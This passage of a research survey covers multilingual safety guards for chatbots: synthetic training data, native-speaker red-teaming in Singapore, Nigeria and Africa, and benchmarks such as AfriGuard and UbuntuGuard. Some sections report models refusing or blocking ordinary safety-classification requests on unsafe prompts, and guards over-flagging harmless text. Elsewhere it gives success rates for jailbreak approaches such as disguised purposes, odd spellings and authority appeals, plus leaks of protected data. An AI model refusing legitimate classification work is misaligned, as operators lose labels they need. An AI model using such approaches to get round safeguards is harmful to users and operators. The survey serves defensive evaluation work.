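| Harder variant | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

For plain Arabic translations, the average implies that at most 1% of labels changed. For the harder Arabic variants, the share could be from 0% to 34%, because the average combines changed labels with changed meanings.

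The developers estimated a variant's difficulty by translating it back into English and measuring its similarity to the original. A prompt whose meaning has changed also scores as difficult, so the group they classed as hardest may contain the most wrong labels. Introducing the harder prompts in stages still raised average F1 by one to two points on three tests. Two of those tests contain only harmful prompts, so they cannot measure whether over-flagging increased.

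### Templates filled with real local names

Another method, which Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) presented in October in *How I Aligned Your Model*, keeps the sentence fixed and changes only certain terms. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. Models are less likely to refuse to translate the resulting sentence. The blanks can then be filled with generic harmful terms, harmless terms, or real local groups, institutions and events.

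The local names come from a "cultural card" that one model writes for each language and another checks. The researchers reviewed cards by hand only for the few languages they had used to develop the method. They turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and 97,120 of these prompts contain local references.

Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated a sample, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so a guard trained on this data could learn to miss harmful content. The labels were also copied from the English originals, although adapting a request to a local culture can make it more serious, for example by naming a real extremist group.

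Neuwinger and colleagues built the dataset for training and testing chat models and have not used it to train a guard. Most of the leading models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the prompts with local names than to the translated ones. But when two prompts differed only in their names and a model failed on just one of them, it was the one with local names about 45% of the time. They therefore use local names to find additional weaknesses rather than as a stronger attack.

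### Can a model supply cultural knowledge it lacks?

Synthetic data can transfer a large model's existing knowledge to a smaller one. The smallest SEA-Guard has 4 billion parameters and learned from prompts that the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION wrote. It scored 61.2 on the content-generation prompts in local languages, almost 14 points higher than Qwen3Guard, which is twice its size, but below the 65.4 that SEA-LION achieved with ten reasoning passes.

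Repeated labelling averages out mistakes that vary from one pass to the next, but it cannot add knowledge the model lacks. If the model does not know that a Burmese word is a slur, all ten passes may label the prompt safe, giving a harm score of zero with no sign of doubt. The filters have the same weakness because they rely on a model to judge whether a prompt fits its country.

Native speakers can find bad samples, but reviewing what a model has written is a poor way to discover what it left out. SEA-Guard's list of topics, which includes territorial disputes, lotteries and ghosts, helps, but the model still determines the content for each one. CultureGuard acknowledges that its fixed list of harms may miss some that are specific to a culture.

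Developers can reduce this problem by starting with local text. *TWGuard* (2026) presents a guard for Taiwan whose training data combines real Taiwanese sources with guided variations on them. LionGuard 2 also used models, but mainly to label comments that Singaporeans had written. This way, local people determine much of what the data covers, although a model that labels it can still misjudge unfamiliar references.

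## Red-teaming by native speakers: the Aya project, Singapore and Nigeria

A guard trained on local comments learns how people in one place write, but only about the subjects they posted about. Native speakers who red-team a system choose their own subjects, and they can include harms that a model writing synthetic data would leave out. The exercises described here tested chat models rather than guards, so their findings improve a guard only if its developers use them to retrain it or to set a new threshold.

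### How an exercise runs

In 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran a red-teaming challenge with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Partner institutes in nine countries helped to find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). A group like this may know little of the slang that teenagers or rural speakers use.

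Researchers can also recruit native speakers as freelancers. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) hired two translators for each of seven African languages through the website Upwork. They screened candidates for native fluency and experience in translation or annotation, and everyone they hired had at least a bachelor's degree.

Participants then need a briefing, because most of them aren't AI specialists. Before the Singapore event, the organisers held two online workshops where participants gave examples of prejudice in their own countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants added caste and South Koreans added physical appearance, neither of which was among the organisers' nine categories. A training session covered the software and examples of suitable and unsuitable prompts.

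The scoring rules affect what people write. IMDA gave three points for a biased answer obtained with one message, two points if it took two messages and one if it took three. It also gave bonuses for covering several kinds of bias and for finding new approaches. Without the bonuses, participants could have collected points by repeating one successful prompt with small changes.

Other speakers of the language check the results. IMDA's annotators had half a day of training that included borderline cases, and they left only 17 of 2,209 answers marked as disputed. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each answer in a sample and used the majority label, dropping an answer when all three disagreed. Dropping those answers gives cleaner data, but it may remove the cases that are hardest for a guard to classify.

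Participants also have to read and write disturbing text. Akinode and colleagues warned their annotators, showed them some of the worst material before they agreed to start, and stayed available for questions. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did the annotation themselves with a tool designed to reduce the strain. Warnings help people decide whether to take part, but do not reduce how much disturbing text they see. In TukaBench, one translator per language worked through all 343 newly written harmful prompts.

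### The Aya prompts

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the first large sets of harmful prompts written by native speakers. The paper came from Cohere For AI, the research lab behind the Aya family of multilingual models. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote prompts for a list of harm categories and translated each one into English.

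They also labelled each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide. Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. One example is a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out, should not receive schooling.

| Language | Prompts | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
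| English | 987 | 42% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 24% |
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| Total | 7,419 | 34% |

These shares reflect what the annotators chose to write, so they are not evidence that Arabic speakers face fewer local harms than Filipino speakers.

The annotators wrote the Hindi prompts in Latin letters, as many people do online, but the researchers converted them into Hindi's own script for their experiments. The conversion removed a feature that makes real messages harder for guards to classify.

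To produce training data, the researchers had a language model write variations on 50 global and 50 local prompts per language. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The researchers mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones to train an 8-billion-parameter Aya chat model in six of the languages.

Training the model to imitate the preferred answers reduced the share of harmful answers by 57%. After further training to favour the better answer of each pair, the overall reduction was 55%. Training only on prompts about local harms reduced globally recognised harms by 78%, more than training only on prompts about global harms did.

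GPT-4 both chose the training answers and judged the results, which probably makes the trained models look better than they are. The 57% and 55% figures come from English test prompts that the researchers translated into the other languages, not from the prompts native speakers wrote. The training mixes varied in how much safety data they contained, not in whether native speakers had written the seeds, so the result doesn't show what the native speakers added.

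### Singapore: everyday requests in nine countries

The 2024 challenge brought 54 people to Singapore from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 took part online a month later. They tested Claude 3.5, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 and SEA-LION. Participants from each country tested three of the four models, under code names.

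Participants looked for stereotypes in the models' answers to ordinary requests, first in English and then in a local language (Malay for Singapore). IMDA told them not to use hacking techniques.

| | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Answers that annotators accepted as biased | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

A single message was enough in 86% of the accepted cases. IMDA takes the higher rate in local languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker in those languages, but calls its results only indicative.

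The comparison is weak evidence of a language gap. The percentages are shares of flagged answers, not of all answers, so they depend on how readily people flagged something. Staff linked to IMDA marked the English answers, while each country's own annotator marked the local-language answers. Stricter marking in English could produce the same difference. Participants were also probably better at provoking bias in the language they knew best.

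The individual failures are more useful to a guard's developers. One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes. The dialogue contains no slurs or hostility, so an output guard would have to detect the stereotypes from the pairing of names and crimes.

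A second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether people could make applications reveal protected information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested seven simulated applications, which ran on SEA-LION or Gemma 3. It gives success rates as shares of all attempts, which are a better basis for comparison than flagged answers.

| Success rate by approach (%) | English | Local languages |
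|---|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose of a request | 48 | 59 |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22 | 53 |
| Appeals to authority or social norms | 38 | 26 |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46 | 47 |

Local-language versions were much weaker against unusual spelling, but stronger against appeals to authority. A strategy that worked quickly in Vietnamese did not produce comparable results against systems in other languages, such as Malay, so developers can't assume that a fix for one language will work for neighbouring languages. The challenge concerned leaked data rather than harmful content, so its figures are of little use for estimating how much harmful content a guard would miss.

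### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin: what people did

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six chat models on 400 harmful prompts, each written in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin is an English-based creole that people across Nigeria use every day. The researchers had people judge harm because automated judges are unreliable in these languages.

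| Step | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | Wrote 228 and adapted 172 from existing datasets | None |
| Yoruba versions | A native-speaking linguist corrected the drafts | Google Translate wrote the drafts |
| Pidgin versions | A native speaker translated them | None |
| Answers | None | Six chat models |
| Spotting refusals | Confirmed the results | Searched for refusal phrases |
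| Judging harm, helpfulness and comprehension | Two native speakers per language, with a third person settling disagreements | None |

The prompts mention Nigerian ethnic groups, institutions and materials, but they were first written in English, so they may miss proverbs or insults that would occur only to someone writing in Yoruba.

The reported results come from a sample of 2,160 answers, or about 120 for each model in each language. Differences of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

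| | Harmful answers (%): English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Prompts understood (%): English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 68 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 50 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 16 | 31 | 31 | 74 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 34 | 11 | 46 | 82 | 8 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 13 | 1 | 28 | 99 | 8 |

GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English prompts but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and it gave more than twice as many harmful answers in Yoruba. For three models, the rate of harmful answers was at least 12 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. Stereotypes about Nigerian groups were the hardest category, and 44% of these prompts got harmful answers in Pidgin. These are older models, so current ones may do better.

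### Seeming safe by failing to understand

Qwen3 answered harmfully far less often in Yoruba than in English, but this doesn't show that it is safer in Yoruba, because it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, or about ten of the 120 in the sample. It answered about one of those ten harmfully. In English, it understood nearly all the prompts and answered 13% harmfully. Among the prompts it understood, the rate of harmful answers was therefore roughly the same in both languages, although ten prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

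The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. Annotators may have counted many of its English refusals as failures to understand, since a short refusal gives little evidence of whether the model understood the prompt. The smallest Llama gave harmful answers to more Yoruba prompts than it understood. It sometimes copied the prompt, and a copied insult can count as harmful even if the model didn't understand it.

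TukaBench deals with this by classifying answers as harmful, refused or off-target. Its harmless prompts also provide a check, because they contain nothing for a model to avoid. GPT-4o gave off-target answers to 13% of the harmless prompts in English and 40% in Yoruba.

This kind of safety can disappear when a model improves. On newly written Amharic prompts, Grok 3 gave harmful answers to 13% and off-target answers to 50%. Its successor, Grok 4.3, gave fewer off-target answers (27%) but more harmful ones (18%). An operator who decided not to screen a language because tests found little harm would need to retest after every upgrade of the chat model.

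A guard that understands a language poorly still has to label every message, so it misses harm or flags harmless messages. If the chatbot is equally weak in that language, its garbled answers can hide the guard's mistakes until a better chatbot replaces that one.

### What adapted prompts find that translations miss

Translated prompts are inadequate for testing disinformation because false political stories follow local disputes, as Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anecdoctoring*. They instead generated prompts automatically from 9,815 fact-checking articles from India and the United States. This method needs fewer people, but works only where local journalists publish fact-checks.

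TukaBench lets researchers compare two versions of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a widely used English benchmark. In one version, human translators kept the original Western references. In the other, native speakers adapted the prompts to African settings before translation. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about national exams in Uganda. The averages below cover nine chat models, each tested in seven African languages except Grok 3, which was tested in six.

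| Answers (%) | Harmful | Off-target | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original prompts | 5.8 | 1.8 | 92.4 |
| African languages, literal translations | 15.3 | 10.5 | 74.2 |
| English, adapted prompts | 17.0 | 7.0 | 76.0 |
| African languages, adapted prompts | 20.5 | 20.2 | 59.3 |

Adapted prompts produced more harmful answers than literal translations in the African languages, so a translated test would have made the models look safer than they are. But the increase was even larger in English, from 5.8% to 17.0%. Much of the weakness that the adapted prompts exposed therefore involves local content and also exists in English, so translating the prompts into English would not remove it.

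Local content may not explain the whole increase. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained models to refuse its exact prompts. The adapted versions are also more detailed than the originals.

TukaBench's 343 newly written prompts would make a less fair comparison, because the researchers removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. When they mixed English into these prompts, off-target answers became less common, but harmful answers did not consistently increase. Better understanding sometimes led to a refusal and sometimes to a harmful answer.

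Oppong and colleagues compared literal and localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by examining the internal numbers of small chat models. They averaged these numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r, is a direction that earlier research links to refusal. They calculated the same difference, t, in each African language and measured how much of r it contained:

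retained share = 100 × (t · r) ÷ (r · r)

In an invented example where r is (4, 0) and t is (0.4, 3), the retained share is 1.6 ÷ 16, or 10%. The model still separates harmful from harmless prompts in the second language, but mostly in a direction unrelated to refusing in English.

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. Localising the prompts changed the share by no more than about three percentage points, in no consistent direction. The main obstacle for these models seems to be the language itself.

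This can be consistent with TukaBench. Oppong and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimated chance that these models would begin a standard refusal was only about 1% for both kinds of prompt, so localisation could hardly lower it. TukaBench's models refused 74% of the literal translations, so adapted prompts had much more room to reduce refusals. Many guards are as small as the models Oppong and colleagues tested, but developers train them specifically to classify, so the result may not apply to them.

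None of these projects makes a strict comparison between translated and native-written prompts. Akinode and colleagues started from English and had people correct machine translations, as did Oppong and colleagues. People wrote the Aya prompts and the local-language half of the Singapore challenge in their own languages, but neither project has literal translations of a matching English set.

### Where automated judges go wrong

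GPT-4.1 labelled the answers in the TukaBench comparison. To check its labels, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers of six languages label answers from five models to the same 50 prompts.

| | GPT-4.1's agreement with native speakers (%) |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 80 |
| Hausa | 70 |
| Chichewa | 66 |
| Yoruba | 61 |
| Igbo | 58 |
| Amharic | 57 |

Newer judges did only slightly better. Gemini 3.5 averaged 70% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

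The errors also seem to make the chat models look safer than they are. Native speakers labelled 33% of the answers in their sample as harmful and 35% as refusals. On the full set of prompts, GPT-4.1 labelled 18% of the same five models' answers as harmful and 66% as refusals. If the 50 prompts are typical, the real share of harmful answers is nearly twice the automated figure.

This is some of the most direct evidence about guards in this group of studies, because output guards also label answers. It matters for training too, because a developer who collects prompts from native speakers but has a language model label the answers would add many wrong labels to the guard's training data.

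### From finding failures to fixing a guard

A guard might have caught some of the harmful answers that participants got from a chatbot. To find the guard's failures, its developers have to run it on those prompts and answers, and then work on the ones it gets wrong.

Retraining a classifier requires harmless examples as well as harmful ones it missed, as the false alarms from HaloGuard's early version showed. As a by-product, the Singapore challenge produced 449 useful harmless examples, which were local-language answers that participants flagged but annotators did not consider biased.

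Those answers and the 927 accepted ones come to about 170 per local language. That is enough to set a new threshold, by the estimate in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, but only if the examples resemble the traffic the guard will receive. Red-teaming results may not, because they are all suspected failures.

Suppose a guard catches 60 of 100 harmful messages and flags 45 of 900 harmless ones. Its developers lower the threshold until it also catches 30 of the 40 it missed. On a test set of only those misses, this looks like a large success. But if the guard now flags 180 of the harmless messages, the share of flagged messages that are harmful falls from 57% to 33%. The developers would see this drop only if they also tested on ordinary messages.

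Few studies seem to have tested a model before and after retraining it in response to native-speaker red-teaming. The Aya experiment did, but with a chat model rather than a safety classifier. The closest result for a classifier comes from Tan and colleagues, who greatly improved Llama Guard 3 by training it on Singlish data, though that training was not a response to failures that native speakers had found by red-teaming.

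The other projects mostly stop at finding failures. IMDA planned to turn the 2024 data into benchmarks for testing chat models. After the 2026 challenge, it advised developers to tune and calibrate their systems separately for each language with native-language data, add newly found leaks to their filters, and run the same prompts again. IMDA gives no error rates for a system that has followed this advice. Anyanwu et al. and Akinode et al. measured failures without retraining anything.

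Newer chat models give fewer harmful answers to the same prompts. On TukaBench's literal translations, the share of harmful answers in the African languages fell from 15% with GPT-4o to 3% with GPT-5.2. On the adapted prompts, it fell from 28% to 11%. Many things changed between those two models, so these results don't show whether red-teaming caused the improvement.

A proper test of a safety classifier would split the participants into two groups, because prompts from the same person tend to resemble each other. Developers would retrain the classifier on one group's prompts and measure how many harmful prompts it misses from the other group. They would also measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary messages in the same language before and after retraining. To find out whether native speakers were worth involving, they would train a second classifier on the same number of translated English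 prompts and compare the two.

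## AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard: synthetic data checked by native speakers

Native speakers can find harms that a model would leave out, but writing thousands of harmful prompts is slow and unpleasant. Two African projects used language models and machine translation for most of the writing, then had native speakers check the results. AfriGuard is a set of safe and harmful requests for training and testing guards. UbuntuGuard tests whether a guard can apply written rules about how a chatbot should answer people in a particular country.

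### From a scenario in Goma to a Swahili prompt

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers based their ten categories of harm on an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the work of two experts on AI governance in Africa. They then used Grok 3 to generate about 500 scenarios in English for each language, set in countries where people speak that language. They chose Grok 3 because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics or lacked recent local information.

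For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe prompts and two unsafe ones. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid organisations helping refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. One safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there legally. One unsafe prompt is a request for a phishing email seeking cryptocurrency donations in the name of the UN refugee agency's Goma office. Because both kinds of prompt share a setting, a guard can't do well by flagging every mention of refugees or Goma.

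Three native speakers per language judged whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic. They also labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe and chose its category of harm. The team translated the prompts with Google's translation service, and native speakers reviewed the translations so that the team could correct them. This produced about 2,000 prompts per language. The team kept roughly half for testing, and no test prompt shares a scenario with a training prompt.

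### What the native speakers could change

The native speakers could reject a scenario that would not happen in their country, overrule Grok 3 on whether a request was harmful, and report a translation that sounded wrong. They did not have to write harmful prompts themselves, which reduced their exposure to disturbing material.

Native speakers rated about 99% or more of the scenarios as plausible and authentic in nine of the ten languages, and about 85% in Wolof, although a score of 3 out of 5 was enough to pass. Some of the events the model generated were too rare for the three local annotators to recognise, but the researchers found news articles and Facebook posts that supported them.

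But the native speakers could not add harms that Grok 3 had not generated, and they labelled the English text. The Swahili version of the phishing request follows the English almost clause by clause. This process would not produce the slang, altered spellings or code-switching of real messages. By contrast, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* contains 4,216 tests from participants in an open challenge, and some of those tests are code-switched.

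AfriGuard also leaves out most borderline prompts. The researchers instructed Grok 3 to write "benign" prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" ones. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on which were which, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.985, compared with 0.71 for the safe and harmful labels on SEA-SafeguardBench's content-generation prompts. Part of this agreement came from a second round, when the researchers asked annotators in languages with lower agreement to review their labels. A high score on AfriGuard therefore shows that a guard recognises clear cases, but is weak evidence of how it would handle prompts that are merely sensitive.

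### Scores close to guessing

The main measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 for unsafe prompts and the F1 for safe ones. About half of the prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50. A guard that flagged only 21% of the unsafe prompts and no safe ones would score about 53.

Nearly half of the dedicated guards that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53.1 or lower in the African languages. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 53.1, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored lower. Guards that were better at recognising unsafe prompts often had larger gaps between English and the African languages, because a guard that does poorly in English has less room to score lower in other languages.

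Closed general-purpose models did much better. The main exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a gap of about 15% between English and the African languages. An operator who uses that model could recover up to about 15% by translating messages into English.

The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Qwen with extra training on African-language text, which scored 90.6. It is the same size as the smaller ShieldGemma, so a guard doesn't need to be very large to do well on these prompts if the underlying model has been trained on the languages. The 4-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher in the African languages than in English, but this doesn't show that it is strong in them, because its English score was only 41.8 before training in the paper's fine-tuning experiment.

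All the models had more trouble naming the category of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had an average F1 of 54 across the ten categories in the African languages, and no dedicated guard exceeded 33. No model scored above 17 on the hardest category, "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal.

Sunflower, another model adapted to African languages, scored only 58 at naming the category in English and 55 in those languages, so language is not the main obstacle to this task. An operator who sets a different threshold for each category, as HaloGuard's developers do, would have trouble even with perfectly translated messages.

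### Which guards miss harm and which flag too much

Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm in the African languages. The other guards, including ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and DynaGuard, tended to flag harmless prompts. The closed general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

WildGuard was trained on English examples, so an unsafe request in Oromo may not resemble anything it learned to flag. This would also explain its very low score on Tamil. PolyGuard also flagged too much in the hate-speech test by Sabadin and colleagues.

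The weaker open general-purpose models also flagged too many messages as unsafe. The instructions may have contributed, because one of the five told the model to prefer "unsafe" when in doubt, and a model that understands little of a message will often be in doubt.

A lower threshold might help Llama Guard or WildGuard, but the published F1 scores can't show whether it would, so an operator would first have to check each model's AUC in each language.

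### A small guard trained on the expanded data

The researchers also made AfriGuard-XL, a larger set of English prompts covering 40 countries. No one checked or translated these prompts. They trained AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter encoder for African languages, on AfriGuard-XL and the AfriGuard training data to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They describe the resulting guard as competitive with ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters.

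This is a low bar, since ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1. The small guard also has a large advantage because Grok 3 wrote both its training prompts and the test prompts, using the same instructions. In the Goma example, the safe prompt is a question that begins "What are" and the unsafe one is a command that begins "Write". A classifier could learn these patterns in Grok 3's prompts without learning much about harm. The word-based check that SEA-Guard's developers used to find such shortcuts would help here.

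The scenarios in the test set are new to the guard, so it has not memorised them. But Azime and colleagues tested it only on AfriGuard, where it still did better in English than in the African languages. They leave a detailed comparison of the original and expanded data to future work, so it is unclear whether the unchecked English prompts helped. A test on prompts that people wrote in these languages would show how much the guard has learned beyond Grok 3's style.

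### Rules for a particular country

AfriGuard uses the same label categories for every country. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the guard a written policy with each conversation and has it judge whether the chatbot followed the policy.

The synthetic data is based on questions written by 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question and its context into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models then wrote short conversations based on the question, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them.

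In one conversation, a Nigerian woman asks whether to become a pastor, having heard that pastors are rich. Under the policy, the chatbot must never present the job as a path to quick wealth, must question rumours about lavish lifestyles, and must explain that denominations differ on ordaining women. The chatbot suggests that she start her own ministry and says it could be lucrative. This reply breaks three of the policy's seven rules, but a guard with fixed categories such as violence or hate would be unlikely to flag it.

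The experts supplied only the questions, so the rules' standards of what is appropriate in each country come from GPT-5. Native speakers also had a smaller role than in AfriGuard. One speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba reviewed 20 machine-translated policies and conversations. The researchers used these reviews to choose a minimum score on an automatic measure of translation quality, and applied that minimum to every language. This removed three-quarters of the Igbo test cases, leaving 98, and left only 39 in Nyanja. The final test has 2,307 cases in ten African languages.

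### Translating the conversation, the policy or both

The researchers tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models. The table gives F1 for some of them.

| | Both in English | Local conversation, English policy | Both in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
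| CultureGuard (8 billion) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671 billion) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Average of the seven general-purpose models | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |

For the general-purpose models, translating the conversation lowered the average by 17.6 points, and translating the policy as well lowered it by another 6.8. Some of that loss may come from the translations themselves. Before filtering, the translated policies had much lower automatic quality scores than the translated conversations in several languages, including Hausa and Igbo.

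The policy's language mattered far more for some models than for others. The largest gpt-oss-safeguard model lost almost 30 points when only the policy changed from English to the local language. Four of the 15 models, including DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard, did better with a policy in the local language. An operator should therefore test both, but English is the safer default. An organisation that writes its rules in Hausa could have a person translate them into English once, which is much easier than translating every message.

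The F1 scores in the local languages are weaker than they look, because flagging every conversation would score 66.7 if half of them break the rules. CultureGuard scored about the same, 67.0, when everything was in the local language, and the general-purpose models averaged 73.1, only about six points higher. The guards with fixed categories also had a harder task, because many violations fall outside the harms they were trained to detect.

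Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guards that can read a policy, but their results are more mixed. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model beat six of the seven general-purpose models with both English and local-language policies. DeepSeek 3.1, which beat it when everything was in the local language, has more than 30 times as many parameters.

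### The same policy in English and Farsi

UbuntuGuard varies the policy's language only when the conversation is in an African language. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* also varies it for English answers. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and three guards judged every answer against the same policy in both languages.

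A general safety policy could miss serious dangers. For example, telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy sounds harmless but could expose them to arrest or persecution.

When only the policy's language changed, Glider, a guard that scores answers on a five-point scale, changed its score by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, which gave a simple pass or fail, reversed its decision in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge changed its score by two points or more in at most 3.3% of cases, but it gave nearly every answer a high score, so its consistency may reflect leniency rather than good comprehension of Farsi.

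Glider usually agreed more closely with a Farsi-speaking member of the team when it used the English policy. With the Farsi policy, it sometimes criticised answers for names and terms that weren't in them. Some of the differences could be random, because the test was small and the team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once.

A written policy also lets developers use native speakers' findings without retraining a guard. Mozilla.ai's follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes how native speakers first scored chatbot answers in several languages, including Farsi, Arabic and Pashto. The team then turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, into rules. The guard still has to understand the answer well enough to apply the rules, and some rules require facts that the text doesn't contain, such as whether a law is still in force. In a trial with 35 participants,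 giving the judging model web search left 90% of its decisions unchanged.

The policy's language may matter little when the model knows both languages well. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Korean model on workplace decisions, such as whether to answer a customer, ask for confirmation or refuse. They had trained it for this task only in Korean. When both the policies and the scenarios were in English, its accuracy was 0.8 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Letting the model reason before deciding added about 17 points on policies it had not seen. The decisions were not safety labels, however, and Korean has much more digital text than Ewe or Luganda.

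### Using a general-purpose model as the guard

An operator can use a strong general-purpose model with a safety policy in place of a dedicated guard, although running a large model on every message costs more. If the model classifies messages in a language as well as it does in English, the operator may not need a separate fix for that language.

The evidence for this is strongest for plainly harmful requests. Closed models did well on AfriGuard even in low-resource languages such as Wolof and Twi. In SEA-SafeguardBench, too, general-purpose models lost less than half as much performance as dedicated guards when prompts changed from English to a local language.

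Guards for AI agents show a similar pattern. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user's request, the error rates of the leading general-purpose models barely changed. Four guards built for agents were the most affected, changing an average of 2.5% of their decisions in French and about 6% in Swahili and Amharic, beyond normal variation. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, made the same decisions when the request was removed altogether, so it can't have relied on understanding the Amharic. The researchers did not test the other two leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, in Swahili or Amharic.

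General-purpose models seem less reliable at judging answers, since even the newer ones often disagreed with native speakers on TukaBench. AfriGuard's results look much better. Reviewers accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of how safely a chatbot had behaved in 92% of cases in Amharic, 96% in Swahili and 90% in Yoruba. However, the reviewers were checking labels the model had already given, and may have accepted plausible ones that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The model also received the correct safe or unsafe label for the user's prompt, which a guard would not have in normal use.

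Smaller general-purpose models can improve with training. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, to answer safe prompts and refuse unsafe ones. Its weighted F1 for labelling prompts in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, although they had not trained it directly on that task. The test prompts again came from the same process as the training data.

### Models that refuse to judge

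A general-purpose model may refuse to classify harmful text, just as some models refuse to translate it. The AfriGuard team asked three models to judge chatbot answers and counted how often a request still failed or was blocked by the model's safeguards after up to three retries.

| Judgements blocked (%) | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
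|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 11 | 63 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gemini blocked about seven times as many judgements on unsafe prompts in the African languages as in English, leaving those prompts with no label. An operator who tested it only in English would expect few blocks. If the operator's software let through every message without a label, many more unsafe messages would get through in Hausa or Zulu than in English.

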